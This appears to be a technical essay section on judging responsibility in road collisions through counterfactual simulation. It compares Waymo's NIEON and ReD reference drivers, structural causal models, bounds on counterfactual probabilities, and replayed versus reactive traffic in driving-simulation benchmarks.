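Norms give little guidance on how quickly a driver should brake, so traffic-safety researchers simulate a competent human driver. Waymo's established model, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), predicts when such a driver would respond to a threat, and a second model simulates the braking and steering. The predicted response time varies because drivers react sooner to some threats than to others.

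*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's software in 16 conflicts reconstructed from ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In each conflict, the simulated car had to respond to somebody else's unexpected move.

| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
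| Serious injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

A lead of two collisions is small, though the software also had the lower injury risk in all 16 cases. Waymo first released the study in 2022, so the software it tested is much older than today's. In an earlier study, the same researchers replaced the human drivers in the Chandler crashes with the software. It avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of collisions when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The software was the same in both roles, so the answer to "what would a better driver have done?" depends partly on which driver the investigator replaces.

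Scanlon and colleagues call NIEON an always-attentive driver that does not exist in the human population, so it is a demanding standard for reactions. The company chooses how demanding to make it. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes adjusting the model's response time, which is similar to choosing a percentile of human drivers, and ties the setting to a minimum level of acceptable risk.

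NIEON sets a much lower standard for driving before the conflict. The simulated human approaches the conflict just as the automated car did, at the same speed, so that the comparison isolates emergency reactions. A car that arrives too fast is therefore compared with a human driving equally fast. The comparison also gives no credit to a car cautious enough to avoid conflicts entirely, because there is nothing to simulate.

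Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects to this because the model leaves out the earlier caution that Koopman expected near the school. Koopman applies the same reasoning to a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, that hit an opening car door six days before the Santa Monica collision. A careful driver who had just seen somebody park might have slowed down or moved over. To apply this standard, an investigator has to know what was visible beforehand and judge how much caution it called for. That judgment is more open to hindsight bias than a reaction time is.

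In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD, for "Reference Driver", which it developed with Delft University of Technology. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the design. At each moment, the simulated driver goes through four steps:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow. It can't detect growth below a threshold.
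2. It predicts many possible paths for the vehicle, favouring those that obey traffic norms until the vehicle breaks one.
3. It adds up "surprise", a measure of how badly the situation is turning out under its current plan.
4. Once the total reaches a threshold, it makes a new plan, which can involve braking, steering or both.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to match human behaviour in two scenarios, a vehicle braking ahead and an oncoming vehicle cutting across, then tested it without further tuning on a third, a vehicle failing to give way at a junction. In simulations with a vehicle braking ahead, the model typically braked without steering when it was travelling at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds. At 25 metres per second with a gap of one second, it braked and steered. These tests assess how closely the model matches human driving, but not whether it drives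 as carefully as people should.

Waymo says ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. This could answer Koopman's objection, but only if the simulation starts early enough for ReD to set its own approach speed. One goal in Schumann and colleagues' design is to maintain a desired speed, and someone has to decide what that speed should be near a school. Waymo's announcement gives no crash-prevention figures for ReD, so NIEON's are still the ones to use.

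### Doing nothing

The but-for test is about what would have happened without an action, but George and colleagues point out that road users can't choose not to act, since not moving and not stopping both affect everyone else. In their own baselines, the default is usually to stand still on the grid and to keep the same speed (zero acceleration) in continuous motion. Either could count as doing nothing, but they are nearly opposite choices for a driver approaching a child.

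If doing nothing means driving on, even weak braking counts as an improvement, so the standard favours anyone who made some effort, however late. It also fails completely when the fault was an omission. A driver who saw the child and never braked has already done nothing, so the alternative outcome is the same collision.

Deleting an action works much better when something definite would have taken its place. When Waymo tested its cars with trained operators at the wheel, the operators could take over from the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) simulated what would have happened after each takeover if the same version of the software had kept driving. Over 6.1 million miles, mostly in 2019, this produced 29 simulated contacts with other road users or objects, on top of 18 real ones. More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no contact in simulation.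 The investigator needs only a copy of the software and a model of how nearby road users would have reacted, not an opinion about good driving.

### The fewest changes

Under the final standard, the investigator chooses the replacement by searching for the smallest departure from the recording that would have led to a better result. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, introduced this search for a single decision-maker who takes a series of actions. They measure a departure by the number of actions that differ. The investigator sets a limit of k changes, and the search finds the alternative within that limit that has the highest expected total reward. The investigator can find the fewest changes needed by raising k from zero until the expected result is good enough.

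Trying every sequence would take far too long, so the search works backwards. Let h(s, r, c) be the best expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes left. If a is the recorded action at that step, there are two options:

repeat a: R(s, a) + Σ (over all s′) P(s′ | s, a) × h(s′, r − 1, c)

switch to a′: R(s, a′) + Σ (over all s′) P(s′ | s, a′) × h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

Here R is the immediate reward, and h(s, r, c) is the larger of the two values, using the best available a′. Switching uses one change, and when c is 0 the agent can only repeat its recorded action. The probabilities P account for what the recording shows about chance. This requires an extra assumption, which later, robust versions of the search relax.

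Tsirtsis and colleagues tried the search on records of 73 people receiving cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The actions were session themes, and the reward was higher when symptoms were milder. With up to three changes, most patients' expected results improved only modestly, but the improvement exceeded 3% for 20% of patients and reached 9.5% for one. For that patient, the search repeatedly replaced sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, particularly when the patient began to get worse. A clinical psychologist considered these changes sensible. This is encouraging, but one expert's approval of one case is weak evidence that the changes would have worked.

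Applying the search to several agents creates a different problem, because the easiest fix may not involve whoever was at fault. In the tank with a main valve and two feeders, closing the main valve takes one change and closing both feeders takes two, so the search identifies only the main valve's operator. The standard is therefore lenient toward agents whose mistakes were harmful only in combination.

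The number of changes also depends on how the investigator defines an action. Suppose a driver goes too fast for ten steps. If each action sets the speed for one step, slowing down throughout takes ten changes. If each action sets the acceleration, one change is enough, because braking once lowers the speed for every step that follows. A pedestrian who should have waited may need only one change under either definition.

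### One collision under three standards

The choice of standard can change the comparison considerably. In the Santa Monica collision, the taxi braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl. If it had taken no action, it would have hit her at 17 mph. Waymo estimated that a competent driver would have hit her at 14 mph.

The alternative speed could come from a norm, such as the 15 mph limit of the school zone that the taxi had just left. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. The taxi braked from 17 mph to at most 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by at least 289 − 36 = 253. At 15 mph the square is 225, so the taxi could have stopped within the same braking distance. This assumes that the girl would have run out at the same distance from the car and behaved in the same way.

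| Standard | Replacement | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| no action | the taxi carries on at 17 mph | 17 mph |
| competent driver | an attentive human reacts, starting from 17 mph | 14 mph |
| norm | the taxi approaches at 15 mph and brakes | no contact |

The taxi made the collision less severe compared with no action or the attentive driver, but its speed was a but-for cause compared with the norm. That norm is open to dispute, because the NTSB put the limit at the point of impact at 25 mph. The taxi was already within that limit, so its speed would not need replacing and it would bear no responsibility under the norm.

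Whether the attentive driver hits the girl also depends on the approach speed. In Waymo's model, the human's later braking slows the car from 17 to 14 mph, which lowers the square of the speed by 289 − 196 = 93. That reduction is enough to stop a car from 9 mph, where the square is 81, so the same human with the same reactions would have missed the girl if the car had approached at that speed.

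## Keeping chance events the same in the alternative world

The Santa Monica calculations assume that the taxi's brakes would have gripped equally well in the alternative. That is reasonable on a dry road, but on ice the same action can have different outcomes. Suppose a driver brakes late at an icy junction, slides into it and hits another car. At this junction, a car stops in time with probability 0.8 if the driver brakes late and 0.9 if the driver brakes earlier. Would earlier braking have prevented this crash?

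The probability that earlier braking would have worked may be lower than 0.9, because that figure describes a fresh attempt and the investigator already knows that late braking failed in this one. Late braking fails only one time in five, so the ice may have been unusually bad. If it was, earlier braking was also less likely to work than usual.

Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two questions, "what will happen if..." and "what would have happened if...". An interventional prediction answers the first by drawing new chance events after the change, as Niu and colleagues' score does. A counterfactual prediction answers the second by keeping the chance events that the recording reveals. The but-for test concerns the crash that happened, so it needs a counterfactual prediction. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy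 Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, point out that medical malpractice cases already depend on counterfactual predictions, because the claimant has to show that the injury would not have occurred without the lapse in care.

### Separating chance from everything else

In a structural causal model (SCM), each observed variable has an equation that fixes it from its direct causes and a noise variable, and the model also states how likely each value of the noise is. Once the noise has a value, nothing random remains. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, write an MMDP in this form. The next joint state is

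sᵗ⁺¹ = f(sᵗ, aᵗ, Uᵗ)

where Uᵗ is the noise at step t. Each agent's action has a similar equation, with its own noise in case the agent randomises. All the noise variables are independent of one another.

The function f contains more information than the transition probabilities because it also specifies which next state a given chance event would have produced after each joint action the agents did not take.

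In one possible SCM of the icy junction, U is how slippery the road is, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Late braking stops the car if U is at most 0.8, and earlier braking stops it if U is at most 0.9. A counterfactual prediction then takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the noise from the recording. Late braking failed, so U lies between 0.8 and 1, and every value in that range is equally likely.
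2. Change the action from late to earlier braking, and leave the inferred range of U alone.
3. Recompute the outcome. Earlier braking works if U is at most 0.9, which covers half of the range, so the answer is 0.5.

Skipping the first step gives the interventional answer of 0.9. In a longer run, the investigator infers the noise at every time step and recomputes the states from the changed action onwards.

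### Why the data cannot settle the answer

Ice can also vary from place to place. Suppose a single small patch forms overnight, at the late braking point with probability 0.2, at the earlier point with probability 0.1, and otherwise somewhere harmless. If late braking failed, the patch was at the late point, so earlier braking would certainly have worked. If patches instead form at the two points independently, with the same probabilities, the failure of late braking gives no information about the earlier point, and the probability that earlier braking would have worked is 0.9.

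Now imagine 100 drivers who all brake late, of whom 20 crash and 80 stop. The models disagree about what would have happened to each group if everyone had braked earlier:

| Ice | Of the 20 who crashed, would have stopped | Of the 80 who stopped, would still have stopped | Total who stop | Answer for a driver who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equally slippery everywhere | 10 | 80 | 90 | 0.5 |
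| independent patches | 18 | 72 | 90 | 0.9 |
| one patch, in one place or another | 20 | 70 | 90 | 1 |

All three models predict that 80% of late brakers and 90% of early brakers will stop, so stopping rates can't show which model is right. Telling drivers when to brake in an experiment wouldn't help either, because no driver can brake both late and early on the same approach.

Models that fit these rates can give any answer from 0.5 to 1, depending on how much the two failures overlap. The minimum is 0.5 because earlier braking fails for 10 drivers in 100, so even if all 10 were among the 20 who crashed, the other 10 would have stopped. *TACC* (2026) states the general point that infinitely many joint distributions are compatible with the same two separate distributions.

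The answer is not identifiable. Triantafyllou and colleagues call a probability identifiable if it has the same value in all structural causal models (SCMs) with the same causal structure and the same distribution of observed data.

The difficulty does not arise if the recorded outcome was certain. At the snowy junction from the first section, neither vehicle braked, and a vehicle that doesn't brake is certain to keep going. We therefore learn nothing about the ice from the recording, and the chance that braking would have stopped the first vehicle is 0.8 under every SCM.

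### Assumptions that narrow the answer

One way to get a single number is to assume noise monotonicity. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes such that, for any causes c and any two noise values u₁ < u₂,

f(c, u₁) ≤ f(c, u₂)

More noise can then never produce a lower-ranked outcome, whatever the agents do. The slippery road example meets this condition if stopping is ranked below crashing, and it gives 0.5. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that if every variable satisfies the condition for a known ranking, the counterfactual effects they study are identifiable. They also show how to build such an SCM for any MMDP. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) concludes that the assumption limits only the counterfactuals an investigator can describe, not the environments or policies. Observed behaviour therefore can't show the assumption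 to be wrong.

Its weakness is the ranking, which is obvious for stopping and crashing but not for four positions on a road. Oberst and Sontag give an example in which outcome 2 happened:

| Outcome | Probability after the recorded action | Probability after the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 (recorded) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 happens when the noise is between 0.25 and 0.5. After the alternative action, the same noise always produces outcome 3 under this ranking, but always outcome 4 if the ranking is 1, 2, 4, 3. Two investigators who use different rankings could therefore each be certain of a different result.

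Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the effect of assuming a wrong ranking of the moves in a simulation where six agents move through a network and try to spread out evenly. They knew the correct ranking, and found that assuming a wrong one could cause large errors. Reversing the correct ranking caused little error, as one would expect, because it keeps the same chance events grouped together and only reverses the scale.

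Outcome 3 is a strange result in the table, since the alternative makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 exactly as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such results with an assumption called counterfactual stability. Let i be the recorded outcome, pᵢ its probability after the recorded action and p′ᵢ its probability after the alternative. For any other outcome j,

if p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ, the outcome would not have been j

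The outcome changes from i to j only if the alternative makes j more likely relative to i. In the table, outcome 2 has a ratio of 1 and outcome 3 has a ratio of 0.83, so stability rules out outcome 3. Outcome 4 has a ratio of 2.5, so it remains possible.

When there are only two outcomes, stability implies that a change which makes stopping more likely overall never makes a driver crash who would otherwise have stopped. This gives 0.5 at the icy junction. With more outcomes, stability leaves room for many answers, so Oberst and Sontag choose a particular SCM that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model:

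outcome = the j with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ

Each gⱼ is a separate draw from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The model is equivalent to a race in which each possible outcome gets a random time from the same exponential distribution. The investigator divides each time by the outcome's probability, and the shortest result wins, so likely outcomes win more often. To make a counterfactual prediction, the investigator generates many sets of draws, keeps those in which the recorded outcome wins, and reruns these races with the same draws but the new probabilities.

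The model is convenient because it works for any list of probabilities, but Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data alone can't distinguish it from other models that produce the same probabilities. It also treats all outcomes symmetrically. *TACC* uses it for outcomes with no natural order, which describes accidents poorly because the model can't represent that a near miss has more in common with a light bump than with a fatal crash.

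Another objection, made by Beckers (2025) in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, is that stability builds in a bias towards whatever actually happened. This bias can be useful for comparing two language models efficiently, but it makes it harder to find what an accident investigator is looking for, which is changes that would have led to a different result. At the icy junction, stability gives 0.5, the lowest answer that fits the data. It always gives the lowest such answer when there are two outcomes, so it favours the driver whose action is under investigation.

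### Whether hidden luck exists at all

These assumptions all treat chance as a hidden fact that stays the same when the action changes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defends this approach, but the statistician Philip Dawid has long objected that in many cases there is no such fact. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) proposes a compromise. If a model includes every real cause, any remaining chance is genuine, and the outcome of one action carries no information about what another would have produced. Earlier braking would then have worked with probability 0.9.

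Beckers suggests that the best candidates for complete models are systems that people have built, such as computer programs. The junction is a bad candidate because the model omits how slippery the road was that morning, a real property that somebody could have measured. An investigator could narrow the range by finding out where the ice was. A uniform sheet over the whole road would move the answer towards 0.5, while a single frozen puddle at the late braking point would move it towards 1.

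### Reporting a range

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, avoid choosing one SCM and calculate the range of answers across all those that fit. In principle, this means considering every complete list of which next state would follow each combination of state and action, then assigning probabilities to the lists. A grid of 16 cells with four moves already has 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷, such lists. They prove that the answer nevertheless reduces to a short formula. If q is the probability of the recorded outcome after the recorded action, and p is the probability of the outcome of interest after the alternative, then

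lowest value = max( 0, (p − (1 − q)) / q )

highest value = min( 1, p / q )

For the junction, q = 0.2 and p = 0.9, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. If q is 1, both limits equal p, and the range widens quickly as q falls. If the recorded crash had a probability of only 0.05, any p between 0.05 and 0.95 would give a range of 0 to 1, and the investigator would learn nothing. Accidents are usually improbable, so the formula tends to be least informative in the cases that most need explaining.

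To tighten the limits, Lally and colleagues assume stability and add a condition of their own, counterfactual monotonicity. (It differs from noise monotonicity and needs no ranking.) If P is an outcome's ordinary probability after the alternative action and P̃ is its counterfactual probability, the condition requires

P̃(recorded outcome) ≥ P(recorded outcome)

P̃(j) ≤ P(j), for every other outcome j that could have followed the recorded action

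Seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the alternative, and failing to see a possible outcome can't make it more likely. They motivate the condition with a toy case in which the system moved from state 0 to state 1, and the question is where it would have gone from a different starting point:

| Next state | Probability in the recorded situation | Ordinary probability in the alternative | Range without assumptions | Gumbel-max | Stability and counterfactual monotonicity |
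|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 1 (recorded) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Gumbel-max shifts probability from state 0 to state 2 for no evident reason, since the two were equally likely in the recorded situation and neither happened. Both states lost the recorded race, so both had slow draws. This adds the same delay to each, but dividing by 0.4 magnifies the delay more than dividing by 0.6 does, so state 0 falls further behind. Stability alone doesn't prevent this, because it allows either state's probability to be anything from 0 to 1. Counterfactual monotonicity caps the two probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6, and since they have to add up to 1, each must equal its cap.

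At the icy junction, the two assumptions together give a range of 0.5 to 0.9. Stability alone gave exactly 0.5 earlier, but Lally and colleagues apply it only to the recorded outcome, whereas Oberst and Sontag's version also covers the drivers who stopped. The upper limit falls from 1 to 0.9 because, under counterfactual monotonicity, the crash can't be evidence that earlier braking would have been more effective than it is on average. That excludes the single patch of ice, even though such a patch is physically plausible. The condition is a reasonable default when the investigator knows nothing about the mechanism, but chance events don't have to satisfy it.

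In simulated tasks, the amount of chance affected the width of the ranges far more than the assumptions did. In a grid world with fairly predictable moves, the average width was 0.10 without assumptions and 0.08 with both. When the moves were much less predictable, the widths were 0.65 and 0.55. Lally and colleagues also compared the policy with the best guaranteed result across the whole range with the best policy under Gumbel-max. Theirs had the better worst case in every task, but they had optimised for that, so the size of the gap is more informative. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the average worst-case score was 1,660 for their policies and −85 for those that relied on Gumbel-max, so a policy based on a single SCM can do much worse if that SCM is wrong.

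### When the probabilities are estimates

So far we have treated the figures of 0.8 and 0.9 as exact, but a real investigator would have to estimate them. Suppose the evidence shows only that late braking works between 75% and 85% of the time, and earlier braking between 85% and 95%. Both could then work 85% of the time, so earlier braking might have made no difference to this driver, and the lower limit on the probability that it would have helped drops from 0.5 to 0.

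A model can also omit something important. To demonstrate this, Oberst and Sontag deliberately hid the glucose levels and diabetes status of 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, then trained a new treatment policy on the remaining data. The new policy was worse than the original, yet in about 10% of the runs, the patient had died and the counterfactual analysis implied that they would most likely have lived under the new policy. One of these supposed rescues involved stopping treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Keeping chance events the same did not protect against wrong transition probabilities, although the individual cases did give a doctor something specific to check.

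Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti extended their formulas to estimated probabilities in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (October 2026). They calculate a confidence interval for each transition probability. They then find the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across every set of transition probabilities in those intervals and every SCM that fits such a set and meets their two assumptions. If the intervals contain the true transition probabilities with 90% confidence, the resulting ranges contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence. The limits are exact, except for some lower limits that the quick formula sets lower than necessary.

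They tested this on a grid world in which the true expected score of a better policy was 333. With exact transition probabilities, the average range was 249 to 387. Estimating the probabilities from 10,000 simulated runs widened the range to 183 to 398, and few accident investigators will have even that many comparable runs. With a million runs, the range was 241 to 389. Most of the uncertainty came from not knowing the SCM, so more data would not remove it.

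The same paper uses these ranges to make the search for the fewest changes more reliable. Tsirtsis and colleagues' version of that search relied on Gumbel-max. Lally and colleagues instead look for a minimal robust intervention, which is a policy that meets two conditions:

1. It changes at most k of the recorded actions, and its expected score reaches a chosen target even in the worst case within the ranges.
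2. No policy that changes fewer actions can guarantee the target.

In one run, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action so that it turned back towards the start avoided the fire in most alternative runs, but none of these runs reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% reached it. The number of actions "responsible" for a bad result therefore depends on which better result the investigator has in mind. Across 100 recorded runs per task, the searches based on estimated probabilities needed only slightly more changes than those based on exact ones, while Gumbel-max often underestimated the number. An investigator who relied on Gumbel-max could blame a failure on one agent's mistake alone, even though correcting that mistake wouldn't reliably have prevented it.

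### When the recording loses its influence

Keeping the chance events of the recorded run is useful only while the recording is informative about what could happen in the alternative. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, show how this fails in the Gumbel-max model. Each possible next state has its own noise, and the recording is informative only about the noise of states that could have followed the recorded action. If none of these states could follow the alternative action, the counterfactual probabilities equal the ordinary transition probabilities, and the prediction is no longer specific to the recorded run.

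To prevent this, Kazemi and colleagues restrict the search to alternatives that can return to a situation influenced by the recording within k steps. A small k keeps the alternative close to what happened but may rule out any improvement. In a grid world where the recorded run fell into a dangerous cell at step 3, they found no better alternative until k reached 7. In a simulated epidemic, one person out of ten was infected and the recorded policy did nothing for seven steps. The best alternative was to vaccinate that person immediately, which ended the outbreak but also ended the recording's influence. In both cases, the recording had little influence on the most useful alternatives.

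The loss of influence can also be an artefact of how the investigator describes the states. If the model of the icy junction records only whether the car stopped or crashed, Gumbel-max gives 0.5. If it records where the car ended up, late and earlier braking lead to different positions, so no outcome is common to both and Gumbel-max gives 0.9. The added detail removes the influence of the ice from the calculation, although the road is just as slippery twenty metres further back. The ranges reflect the uncertainty better here. When the two actions have no outcomes in common, Lally and colleagues' assumptions no longer apply, and the range returns to 0.5 to 1.

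Dividing the approach into more time steps has a similar effect. Suppose the driver first either brakes or coasts, and can brake late only in the next step. If coasting is certain to bring the car to the late braking point, the recording gives no information about the noise in the first step, so every SCM gives 0.9 for an attempt to brake in that step. The range disappears only because the model treats the noise in different steps as independent, as if ice at one moment were no evidence of ice a second later. To avoid this assumption, the investigator has to include how slippery the road is in the joint state, even if nobody measured it.

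### Ranking agents when the answer is a range

Now suppose the driver of the other car at the icy junction never braked. Braking would have stopped that car with probability 0.7, and the crash could happen only if both cars entered the junction. If each car has its own independent noise, 0.7 is exact, because a car that doesn't brake is certain to carry on. Let x be the chance that earlier braking would have stopped the first car, where x can be anything from 0.5 to 1.

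With the luck of the recorded run kept in place, the probability of a crash is 1 if nobody changes their action, 1 − x if only the first driver does, 0.3 if only the second does, and 0.3(1 − x) if both do. Averaging over the two joining orders, the Shapley value credits the first driver's change with a reduction of 0.65x and the second driver's with 0.7 − 0.35x. Dividing each by their sum gives the shares:

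| x | First driver, who braked late | Second driver, who never braked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Which driver bears more responsibility depends on the SCM. The second driver does under stability, but the first does if the outcomes of late and earlier braking are independent. Lally and colleagues' two assumptions don't settle the order, because they still allow x to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. An investigator who used Gumbel-max and published only 0.38 and 0.62 would be presenting the effect of an untestable assumption as a finding about the drivers.

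Whichever SCM is right, earlier braking was at least as likely as not to have prevented the crash, and neither driver's share falls below 0.35. The investigator can also report that the ranking changes at x = 0.7, which narrows the dispute about the ranking to whether x is above or below that value. Evidence about the ice may settle this.

With more agents, comparing their separate ranges can make a ranking look less certain than it is. Two drivers who slid on the same ice may have overlapping ranges even though one has the larger share in every SCM, because the same unknown raises or lowers both. It is safer to rank the agents within each SCM and report only the comparisons that hold in all of them.

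## Whether the other agents repeat their actions or respond

Suppose one car is following 20 metres behind another, both travelling at 15 metres per second. A pedestrian steps into the road 45 metres ahead of the front car. Neither driver brakes, and three seconds later the front car hits the pedestrian. If the front driver had braked at once, at a steady 5 metres per second squared, the front car would have stopped halfway to the pedestrian.

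Whether braking avoids a collision depends on the driver behind, who couldn't see the pedestrian and kept a steady speed. If that driver also keeps a steady speed in the alternative outcome, the second car runs into the first after 2.8 seconds. A real driver would have seen the brake lights and slowed down. If both cars brake equally hard, a driver who reacts within 1.3 seconds stops in time, but one who takes two seconds, perhaps because of a phone, hits the front car at 10 metres per second.

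The investigator therefore needs a continuation rule, which is an assumption about what every agent does after the changed step. Under replay, the other agents repeat their recorded actions. Under re-decision, each agent uses its own policy to choose again in the changed situation. A third rule is to assume that every agent behaves as safely as possible.

| Continuation rule | What it requires | If the driver behind was attentive | If the driver behind was on the phone |
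|---|---|---|---|
| replay | nothing about the agents beyond the recording | collision | collision |
| re-decision | a model of every agent's policy | no collision | collision |
| safe behaviour | a planner that finds the safest actions | no collision | no collision |

Replay shows whether the change would have been enough if nobody had adapted to it. Re-decision gives the investigator's best estimate of what would have happened, which is what the but-for test needs. Safe behaviour shows whether anyone could still have prevented the harm. Confusing these questions can produce absurd verdicts. Under replay, for example, the front driver's failure to brake made no difference to whether there was a collision, because braking would only have caused another one. (Defining the outcome as harm to the pedestrian would avoid this particular mistake.)

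Safe behaviour also gives a lower limit on the remaining risk, since by definition no other continuation is safer. Replay gives neither a lower nor an upper limit. It overstates the risk when people would have slowed down, but it can also understate it, because a startled driver might swerve into oncoming traffic.

In Niu and colleagues' method, agents repeat their actions for one step and then behave safely. With half-second steps, the second car would lose 7.5 metres of its gap before braking and would stop in time whether or not its driver was on the phone, so the distraction would not affect the result.

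Replay is most defensible over short periods, because people can't respond to a change before they notice it. In Santa Monica, Waymo's attentive driver differs from the taxi only after the girl has entered the road, so it is reasonable to repeat her movements for the moment before impact. Koopman's driver slows down much earlier, so the girl's recorded run is a much weaker guide to what she would have done.

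### What replay does to collision counts

Developers of self-driving cars face the same choice when they test new software on old recordings. The software soon steers its one car off the path the original driver took, and the simulator has to move everybody else. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a widely used set of 1,282 hours of driving from four cities that offers both options. The other vehicles can either follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, or follow the centre of their lane at a speed set by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula based largely on the distance to the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements, because Karnchanachari and colleagues consider their behaviour too uncooperative to model easily.

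Whether the other vehicles repeated their actions or responded barely affected the overall scores of four planners, the programs that choose a car's route and speed. No score changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking stayed the same. One likely reason is that the score penalises only collisions that are the tested car's fault, so it is largely unaffected when a replayed vehicle drives into the back of that car. This is convenient for comparing planners, but an investigator who wants to know what happened in one run can't rely on an average that leaves such collisions out.

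In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 1,000 hours of driving to control the surrounding traffic. They then tested the same planner with replayed traffic and with the network's reactive traffic. Rear collisions fell from 60 with replay to 2 with reactive traffic. In some of the 60, the tested car was only slightly slower than the original driver, and the replayed car behind, repeating its recorded motion, hit it.

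Other rear collisions exposed a real fault, because the planner had failed to set off at a green light. Reactive traffic removed these collisions too, since the car behind waited. The agent in front may therefore still have been at fault when a collision disappears under re-decision. The number of cases in which the planner was too passive rose from 32 to 124, more than the missing rear collisions can account for. Bergamini and colleagues inspected these cases and found that the planner would not start at a junction while the cars around it were stationary. Replay had hidden this because those cars moved off when they had done so in the recording, and the planner used their movement as a signal to start.

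Replaying the other agents' recorded actions can hide real mistakes or show mistakes that no one made. Those actions were partly responses to what the original driver did, and replay keeps them even though the driver's action has been removed.

*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran four driving systems through 656 pairs of simulations. Each pair used the same scene, once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic. It counted a collision as the tested car's fault unless that car was stationary or a faster vehicle had hit it from behind.

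| Collisions in 656 runs | Replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| not the tested car's fault | 195 | 9 |
| the tested car's fault | 113 | 139 |

Of the collisions under replay that were not the tested car's fault, 98% were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking. Small departures from the recorded speed were evidently enough to cause a collision. An investigator who combined replay with this rule about fault would hold many following drivers responsible for collisions they would probably have avoided. The paper's abstract also states that replay under-counts collisions the tested car causes, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the change in their rate runs from −0.02 to 0.10, so the rise from 113 to 139 could be due to chance.

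### A test built around departures from the recording

A simulator can produce few collisions without modeling responses well. In a common type of benchmark, the model controls every vehicle, including the one under test, and scores well by staying close to the recording. Controlling every vehicle lets it coordinate them to avoid collisions, which it can't do when somebody else's software is driving one of them.

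In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fix the tested car's path in advance and let the model control the surrounding traffic, which can observe the car's position but not its future moves. To construct the paths, they used a planner to generate alternatives to the car's recorded path in nuPlan scenes with nearby traffic. They removed alternatives that stayed too close to the recorded path, left the road, broke physical limits or put little pressure on other vehicles, then checked the rest by hand.

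This left 2,636 scenarios. In 937 the car changes its speed or timing, in 900 it shifts sideways, for example by changing lanes, and in 799 it goes in a different direction. Zhang and colleagues then counted the surrounding agents that were at fault in a collision with the tested car, under replay and with six learned traffic models.

| Control of the surrounding traffic | At-fault collisions per scenario when the tested car departs from the recording | The same count when the model drives the tested car too |
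|---|---|---|
| replay | 0.98 | – |
| CTG | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| VBD | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| MTR | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| SMART | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| CATK | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| TrajTok | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The figure for replay is high partly because the selection favoured paths that would force others to react, so it doesn't estimate how often replay fails after an ordinary change. Comparing the columns is more informative. With SMART, CATK and TrajTok, the other agents almost never hit the tested car when the model also controls that car, but collisions are more than ten times as common when it doesn't. All the learned models imitate recordings, which contain few examples of how people respond to the sort of path the test uses.

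Some of the apparent responses may also be physically impossible. SMART's vehicles exceeded the benchmark's acceleration limits 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% under replay. VBD's vehicles stayed almost entirely within the limits but collided more often. Before accepting that a driver would have avoided a crash, an investigator should check that the car could physically have braked or turned as sharply as it did in the simulation.

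### Predicting what a particular person would have done

These tests mainly score simulated traffic on how well it avoids collisions. Real drivers sometimes crash, so a model whose drivers never do would score perfectly and still be wrong about a driver who was looking at a phone, which is a crucial error when assigning responsibility.

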